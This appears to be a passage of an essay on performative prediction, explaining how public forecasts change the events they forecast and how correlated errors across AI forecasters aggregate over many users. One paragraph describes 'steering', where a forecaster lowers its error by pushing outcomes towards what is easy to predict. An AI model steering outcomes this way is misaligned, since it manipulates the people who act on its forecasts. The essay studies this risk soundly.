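# The combined influence of one forecasting model that answers many users and feeds its successors

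## How can a forecast change the event it forecasts?

A forecast of a social event can change the event because the people who bring it about may read the forecast first. Drivers who see a prediction of light traffic on a road take that road. Depositors who hear that a bank will fail withdraw their money. Economists and sociologists have written about this since the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers took it up around 2020. They use the word "performativity" for the effect a forecast has, through people's reactions to it, on the outcome it forecasts. The word comes from the philosophy of language (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*), where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise.

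This question matters more in practice now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast about as well as the best humans. One system can answer many people, and later systems can learn from what it has published.

### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a precisely worded event, such as 0.7 that a certain bill becomes law by the end of June. One outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was right, so people judge forecasters over many questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the bill becomes law by then and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

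The Brier score normally rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by announcing exactly what they believe.

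All of this assumes that announcing p does not change q. That is true of the weather, which *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) uses as its natural example of an outcome that decisions based on the forecast do not directly affect. The paper contrasts the weather with a firm whose marketing department projects sales far below target. Management responds with discounts and extra marketing, and if these succeed, sales rise above the projection.

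### Self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts

A forecast can make the event it predicts more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-negating). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. If a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the route fills up.

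Which of the two occurs depends on what people do with the forecast, so the subject matter alone does not settle it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A high predicted risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the models are judged only by whether their predictions came true, the readmission model looks inaccurate and the mortality model looks excellent, even though the readmission model did more good.

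A reaction function g(p) gives the true probability of an event once the forecast p has become public. Suppose the event is that a street festival sells out, and g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If forecasters give the festival no chance of selling out, it still does so with probability 0.2. If they say it is certain to sell out, enough people hurry to buy tickets that the probability rises to 0.7. Neither forecast is correct. A forecast that remains correct after publication has to satisfy g(p) = p, and here the only solution is 0.4. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of g.

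In a self-negating case, a higher forecast lowers the probability of the event. Suppose the probability of a jam on a certain road at five o'clock is g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p when the announced forecast is p, because warnings keep some drivers away. The self-consistent forecast is 0.6. If a forecaster ignores the reaction and announces 0.9, the probability when drivers expect a clear road, the jam occurs only 45% of the time. Announcing 0.45 the next day brings drivers back and raises the probability to 0.675. Further corrections give about 0.56 and then 0.62, approaching 0.6 from alternate sides because each reaction is half as large as the change in the forecast that caused it. If the function were g(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

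When people care mostly about what everyone else will do, g tends to be S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For example, g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³) has three self-consistent forecasts, at roughly 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The middle one is unstable because, near it, the probability moves by about 1.2 times any change in the forecast. A forecaster who publishes 0.55 and keeps updating on the results will therefore drift up towards 0.85.

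*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a startup founder who asks an AI system how likely the company is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, though 0.8 only precariously. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them, but the choice strongly influences what happens to the company. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities computed by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has no choice to make.

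### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

In a 1928 thesis on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would invalidate it. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out, Holmes can work out that he will, and the reasoning never ends.

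Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. His central example, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), is a fictitious solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can change. The idea used here is broader than Merton's, since a forecast that was right to begin with can also help bring about the event. Merton mentioned forecasts that defeat themselves, which he called "suicidal" prophecies, only in a footnote.

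Merton's bank poses a problem for Morgenstern's thesis, because the forecast of collapse came true. The bank's reaction function g is S-shaped, with one self-consistent forecast near 0 and another near 1. Merton objected to what happens afterwards, when the prophet cites the failed bank as proof of having been right all along.

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern directly. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which do not affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them quiet. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may move some voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) and others towards the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Both papers concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the prediction.

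For a single probability, the proof is short. The difference g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because g(0) is a probability, and at most 0 when p = 1, because g(1) is at most 1. If g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference cannot change sign without passing through zero. It therefore equals zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point g(p) = p. When the forecast covers many quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

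This argument depends on the event's probability changing continuously with the forecast, which it doesn't always do. A water authority might impose rationing as soon as the forecast probability of a shortage reaches 0.5. If the actual probability is 0.8 without rationing and 0.2 with it, every forecast below 0.5 leads to 0.8 and every forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.2, so no forecast is correct. The problem is smaller when thousands of households respond separately. Each may start filling the bathtub at a particular threshold, but the thresholds differ, so the small jumps add up to a nearly smooth curve.

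The theorem also does not establish whether anyone could find the correct number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the entire reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different function and so a different correct answer. Even a small error can matter. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of the model to farm prices in which the price reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is exactly right and never does otherwise.

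In Palacio-Vera's own model, the requirement is weaker for some groups of people. If a significant share of people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, credibility is what matters, and a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when nobody could have made a correct private one.

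Later theorists reached different conclusions about whether a public prediction can be accurate when it influences the outcome. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the 1954 result with some caution, as holding for "most" self-defeating predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always possible, and computationally efficient, however the predictions influence the data. Perdomo used a newer standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, which roughly requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot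 distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This differs from requiring one number to be exactly right on one occasion, so the water authority example does not contradict Perdomo's result.

Perdomo also showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable, which seems to be the more important half of the result. A correct forecast that a bank will fail and a correct forecast that it will survive are equally accurate, but the depositors would prefer that it survive.

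### Performative prediction in machine learning

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. The standard theory assumes that the model's predictions don't change the source of the data. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and founded the field of performative prediction. Their main tool is the distribution map, D. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that people generate once that model is in use. D corresponds to g in the case of a single forecast.

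Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two senses in which a model can be "best" in this setting. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model would do better. This is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

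In the festival example, the self-consistent forecast does not have the best score. With g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected Brier score after publication simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The self-consistent forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24, while a forecast of 0 scores 0.20, which is better even though the forecast is wrong and the festival still sells out one time in five. The lower forecast scores better because it makes a sell-out rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. A forecaster can therefore reduce its error either by describing the world more accurately or by changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and they call the extent to which a firm can steer people in this way its performative power.

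Performative prediction also differs from the older macroeconomics, in which one central forecast about the whole economy changes what people do. A bank's credit model influences people through a separate prediction for each applicant. A high predicted risk may bring a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants who know about the model may also change their payment habits to look safer. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this case to show that people can alter the inputs to a model as well as the outcome. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on fresh data, which leads to a stable model under suitable conditions.

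### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

Most AI forecasters are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, often run by a program that has them search for evidence and combine several estimates. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better).

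By July 2026 that gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

There are reasons to discount this somewhat. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises that objection. The firm sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none had reliably beaten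 that price, and the two that came close were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. A tie between them may partly mean that both stay near the market price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

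Together, the results support rough equality on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans and that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. Alexander also reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs, and that they have underestimated AI, as have human superforecasters. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did.

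It is harder to measure how widely AI forecasters are used than how well they forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier essay by Alexander, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to give a probability of 7%, with 212 sources; a human team would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. In July 2026 it was the only specialised forecaster Alexander knew of that was open to the public. Ordinary chatbots will give a probability to anyone who asks, so they probably have the larger audience, though there seems to be no public count of how many people ask them for forecasts.

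One person who reads a forecast about the common cold will not change how many people catch it, but a model's forecasts can have much more influence in two ways. Many people may consult the same model at about the same time, so that their reactions push an outcome in the same direction. The model's forecasts, and the events they helped cause, may also become evidence and training data for later models.

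## How do many small reactions to one model add up?

Reactions that push in the same direction add up to much more than the same number of unrelated ones. A model's aggregate influence is the change that all its answers together cause in an outcome.

Users of one model may share a shift in behaviour, an error, or both. Suppose a model correctly tells thousands of farmers that garlic is scarce and expensive this year. They all plant garlic, and next year there is a glut. The model made no error, but it shifted everyone's behaviour the same way. If a model instead gives a million people the wrong hour for an eclipse, they all share the error, but it doesn't change when the eclipse begins. Shared shifts and shared errors add up by the same arithmetic.

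### The arithmetic of correlated reactions

Suppose N people each react by an amount that averages zero and has standard deviation σ, a measure of its typical size. The correlation between two people's reactions runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), and ρ is its average over all pairs. The variance of a total, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for each person paired with each other person. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so:

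variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

The contribution from individuals grows in proportion to N, while the contribution from pairs grows roughly with N².

Now suppose a million people each buy or sell $100 of a share, with equal chances. If they decide independently, buyers and sellers nearly cancel, and the net trade has a standard deviation of 1,000 × $100, or $100,000. If the correlation between any two people's trades is ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about $71 million, some 700 times as much, even though each person still trades $100 and two people picked at random trade in the same direction only 75% of the time.

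Much weaker agreement can still produce a large net trade. Suppose one person in ten trades as the model suggests and the rest decide independently. The average correlation between two people's trades is then about 0.01, which is the chance that both follow the model. Two random people now agree 50.5% of the time, which nobody would notice by watching them. But the net trade has a standard deviation of about $10 million, because 100,000 followers each put $100 on the same side.

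Before anyone knows the model's forecast, people's trades are correlated because they all depend on it. Once the forecast is known, this shared dependence appears as a change in the average trade. If a forecast leads a million people to buy an average of $1 more each, the total rises by $1 million, ten times the standard deviation the total would have if the trades were independent.

### Why shared errors do not average out

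Dividing the total by N gives the average reaction, and dividing the variance by N² gives:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero while ρσ² stays the same. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call ρσ² a floor because adding more AI agents cannot reduce the variance below it. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives an equivalent formula for equally accurate, equally correlated forecasters and traces it to a 1981 paper by Robert Winkler.

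If forecasters are typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1 points, and averaging a million forecasts barely reduces that. These figures assume that each forecaster's errors average zero over many questions. Any shared bias would add to the error that remains after averaging.

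A shared model can make every user's estimate more accurate but the total less accurate. Suppose a million households each estimate how much heating oil they will need. Without a shared model, each is typically off by 10 litres, in unrelated directions, so the total is off by about 10,000 litres. A shared model halves each household's error to 5 litres, but the errors are now all in the same direction, so the total the supplier has to plan for is off by 5 million litres.

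The effective number of forecasters expresses the same limit as a head count. It is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated group. Independent forecasters have an average with variance σ²/N, so setting σ² divided by the effective number equal to the variance above gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For large N, the equivalent number of independent forecasters approaches 1/ρ. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits and found that they tend to be "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives 1/ρ as the bound on how informative a large group of equally correlated experts can be. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026)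 applied the formula to copies of one language model and found that ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters and forty hardly more.

| Average correlation ρ | Chance that two people trade the same way | Standard deviation of a million people's net trade | Effective number of a million forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50.005% | $1 million | 9,901 |
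| 0.01 | 50.5% | $10 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | $32 million | 10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | $71 million | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | $100 million | 1 |

As the crowd's forecasts become more correlated, the crowd provides less information and moves the market more. A million people who repeat one forecast provide only as much evidence as a single forecaster, but they still have $100 million to trade.

### From reactions to outcomes

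The effect of many small reactions depends on how the outcome responds to their total. In the simplest case, the outcome changes in proportion to that total. If a drought forecast leads each of a million households to use 5 litres less water a day, the city uses 5 million litres less a day. The effect on the city can then be calculated by measuring the effect on one household and multiplying it by a million.

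Multiplying one person's effect by the number of users can give a badly wrong answer when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign will buy a closed cinema only if it receives 50,000 pledges by midnight. A million people ask a model whether the campaign will succeed. Each pledges with probability 4.9% after a pessimistic forecast and 5.1% after an optimistic one, independently of the others. The pessimistic forecast leads to about 49,000 pledges and the optimistic one to about 51,000, with a standard deviation of about 220 in each case. The campaign almost certainly fails in the first case and succeeds in the second, so both forecasts are self-fulfilling.

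If one person gets the optimistic forecast and everyone else gets the pessimistic one, that person becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to pledge. The pledge changes the outcome only if exactly 49,999 other people pledge, so the campaign's chance of success rises by about one in ten billion. Multiplying that by a million people gives one in ten thousand, but giving everyone the optimistic forecast raises the chance from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The multiplication fails because the effect of one answer depends on how many others have changed. When half the people have the optimistic forecast, the expected total is 50,000 pledges, and one more optimistic forecast raises the chance of success by nearly four in a million.

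The effect in this example is unusually sharp because nothing else moves people together. A television report or a rainy weekend could easily add or remove thousands of pledges. If such influences give the total a standard deviation of about 10,000, the campaign succeeds about 46% of the time after the pessimistic forecast and 54% after the optimistic one. Each answer then changes the chance of success by about 8 in a hundred million, and a million of these changes do add up to the 8-point difference. The model's effect on the outcome depends on how large a shift it causes compared with the other things that affect everyone at once.

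When capacity is limited, extra demand has little effect on other people until a clinic or a delivery firm is full, and after that each new customer displaces someone. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 AI agents that each had one load a day to send with one of 20 carriers. The carriers together had 30% more capacity than the agents were expected to need, but on the first day as many as 38 agents chose the same carrier. Thirty-eight average loads would weigh about 600 tons, and no carrier could take more than about 70 tons a day.

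The simulated market corrected much of this by itself. Overflow went to the agents' second and third choices, the crowded carrier's price rose, and demand spread out over the following days. When Ezaki and colleagues displayed each carrier's remaining capacity, concentration fell by a third and the shippers' net gain doubled. Dividing the agents among models from three companies had no clearly detectable effect. Telling users how full each option is may therefore help more than giving them different models, at least where capacity is the problem.

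In financial markets, the total acts through price impact, the price change that follows a net purchase or sale. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it for every liquid stock on the Tokyo exchange over nearly eight years. For large orders, their result is approximately:

price change = 0.84 × daily volatility × √(order ÷ daily trading volume)

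The coefficient 0.84 is an average across stocks. For a stock with $1 billion in daily trading and 2% daily volatility, a net order of $71 million moves the price by about 0.45%, and a net order of $100,000 moves it by at most about 0.02%. The larger order is about 700 times the size of the smaller one but moves the price only about 27 times as much. Each additional follower therefore adds less to the price change than the one before, unlike in the cinema campaign, where the effect of each answer grows as the total approaches the threshold. Sato and Kanazawa measured single traders who split large orders into pieces, so applying their law to a crowd of separate traders is an extrapolation.

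### How a more accurate algorithm can leave its users worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that people can lose by sharing an algorithm even if it is more accurate than their own separate judgements. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and err independently, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

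The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
- A firm that hires second, using its own evaluator, gets a better candidate on average if the firm that hired before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however good the evaluators are, there is some algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

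To see why, suppose an algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, and the rival uses it and hires first. A firm using the same list gets the second name on it. With its own evaluator, the firm gets that evaluator's top choice unless the rival has just hired that person, which is better on average, so the firm prefers its evaluator. As the algorithm improves, its advantage eventually offsets the loss of an independent opinion exactly, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either. But the firm would do better with its own evaluator if the rival also used one, because the competition would be weaker. Both firms would therefore gain by going back to their evaluators together. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both end up worse off than if they had both used their own evaluators.

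The loss in the paper's worked examples is small. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions also fail in some standard models of ranking. In one such model, the firm that hires second does equally well with a shared ranking or an independent one of the same accuracy. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it is better for everyone.

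Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that firms choosing advice in their own interest still achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This requires, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far rankings can violate that condition.

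The loss occurs because two firms rely on one opinion when they could have had two. It does not involve performativity, because the ranking does not change how good any candidate is. Any harm from a forecast that also changes the outcome would add to this loss.

### When sharing a good forecast helps

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the case against shared algorithms is weaker than many critics suppose. Separate human evaluators also make correlated mistakes, such as overrating attractive candidates, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less independence than the theorem assumes. A shared algorithm can also combine the opinions it replaces. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they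 all used one estimate no better than any single firm's.

This fits the variance formula. Sharing a forecast doesn't reduce accuracy if the forecast already contains the independent information its users would otherwise have brought. But, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, somebody still has to collect that information, which may cost more than it is worth to the company that builds the algorithm.

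Sharing one model is also easier to defend when users do not compete for the same thing. Everyone in a valley can act on one accurate flood warning, and less accurate independent warnings would leave more people in danger. Even competitors can benefit if their common reaction corrects a mistake, as when traders buy an underpriced stock. In market simulations by Ross and colleagues, AI traders with accurate information brought prices closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. Traders who all received the same misleading commentary drove prices further from the true value.

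## Do users of AI forecasters receive and follow the same forecast?

A model that answers a million people has a large combined influence only if its answers push many of them the same way and they act on those answers. There is good evidence that AI models give similar forecasts, but much less evidence about how far people follow them.

### How similar the forecasts are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes. Spiro defined a model's error on each question as its forecast minus the outcome. The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three forecasters with the models'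 mean error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Some of the questions date from 2019, so their answers may have been in the models' training data. When Spiro excluded 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and right, the mean correlation was 0.78, almost unchanged.

These figures overstate how far the models share misjudgements, because any two forecasters share the luck of the outcome. If two people both correctly give an event a probability of 0.7 and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, though neither misjudged anything. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions, 0.084, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If all of that was luck, luck makes up about half the variance of the models' errors, and models with unrelated misjudgements would still show a correlation of about 0.5. The observed 0.77 is well above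 that, so the models do seem to be wrong or ignorant about the same things. Spiro also compares 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that contrast is probably too strong, because two people answering these questions would share the luck too.

A more recent test, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of remembered answers by recording forecasts for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. It used seven models made by seven companies. The probabilities that two models gave to a win, a draw and a loss had an average correlation of 0.943. Some of this correlation arises only because every model could identify the stronger team. The gain from averaging the forecasts measures disagreement more directly, because with squared errors it equals the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their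 mean. Averaging the seven models improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. Across the three possible results, this means a model's probabilities were typically about 4 percentage points from the group's average.

### Prompts, sampling and personalisation

Spiro used a single prompt that asked only for a number, and set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, close to zero. Real users word their questions differently, mention their own views and get a new random draw each time.

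Begin and colleagues varied some of these conditions. At a temperature of 0.3, the error correlation between copies of one small model was 0.85. At 1.0 it was 0.54, with almost the same accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70% to 62%. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

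Preference training is probably a cause of the similarity. Developers usually finish a language model with this stage, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of models saved before and after preference training. In Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion.

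This comparison concerns copies of the same model, so it helps explain why one model's users get similar answers, but it doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models alike. Most of the models in the study were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rather than making forecasts, and they may all have picked up those misconceptions from similar training text.

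Random differences between answers do little to limit a model's aggregate influence, because they average out over many users if they are independent across users. Suppose wording and sampling scatter a model's forecasts by 10 percentage points around 70%, and the company then releases a version whose forecasts centre on 60%. Two users may get quite different forecasts, but the average forecast falls by 10 points.

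Personalisation has a different effect because it ties the answer to what the user already thinks. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI or human adviser. The AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 with a standard deviation of £18.40. One model gave very different advice to different people because it accommodated their views, and its suggestions came to resemble theirs. An AI forecaster that did the same might give optimists a probability of 0.8 and pessimists 0.4, leaving average opinion roughly unchanged. There is probably less room for this on a question of fact than on a question about generosity. However, none of these experiments sampled forecasts from real users' conversations, so forecasts could be much less similar in everyday use than in the laboratory.

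### Does changing provider restore independence?

Changing provider makes forecast errors less correlated, but they are still far from independent. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the question on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent test-takers would also agree more often than random choice implies.

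The more worrying result is that more accurate models tend to agree with each other more. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and the same difference in accuracy added about 5. If the pattern holds for forecasting, the best models, which people have most reason to consult, will tend to make the same mistakes whoever builds them.

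Tests on old events may understate this similarity, because models may remember some of the outcomes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six versions of Claude and Qwen 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and measured whether the models' squared errors were largest on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.42 for events settled by the end of 2024, which the Claude models could have seen in training, and 0.62 for events settled after June 2025. Most of the increase was among the Claude models.

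Forecasts from some providers are more independent than forecasts from others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same background research on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it from the best team of five forecasts lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Someone who has Gemini's forecast therefore gets more of a second opinion from Grok than from GPT-5, which adds almost none. The results come from a single tournament and are given without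 margins of error, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had language models deliberate in groups on tasks that included sports forecasting. Deliberation made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model. The obvious explanation is that models in the mixed groups made errors that differed more from one another, but a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), points out that the experiment did not directly measure this.

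People may provide a more independent second forecast than another model would. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of ten models' errors and the sizes of a prediction market's errors. That is lower than the agreement Li and colleagues found between models, although the two papers used different questions and slightly different measures. A market would presumably be less independent if its traders all consulted AI.

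### Did human forecasts move after ChatGPT's launch?

If many forecasters had begun to rely on AI, public forecasts should have moved towards the models' answers. Spiro looked for this shift in 179 Metaculus questions open before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023.

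The crowd tended to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecast and the crowd's later forecast may both simply have been closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier one. Spiro therefore used a regression that also accounted for the direction of the eventual outcome. The coefficient on the gap between the models and the crowd was then 0.023 (p = 0.36), so when the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by an extra 0.23 points, which chance could easily explain.

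This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the true effect was as small as the estimate, a study of this size had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models could have moved the crowd's forecast up to about 7% of the way toward their own.

The setting also made an effect hard to find. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to a model, since their crowd was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against the best model's 0.161. The site reports a median that favours recent forecasts, and a few people copying an AI may not move it. The models' answers also came from 2025 and may differ from what a forecaster would have read in February 2023, in which case the regression would miss some of early ChatGPT's influence.

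Spiro found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts either. That variance measures how much the crowd's forecast differs from question to question, so it cannot show whether people answering the same question came to agree more.

Similar mistakes by people and models would not prove that people had followed AI. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd already overestimated the chance of "yes" on much the same topics as the models do now. On technology questions, both put it about 25 percentage points too high. Across five topics, the crowd's biases and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics and about 60 later questions, the change could be noise.

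### How far people move in experiments

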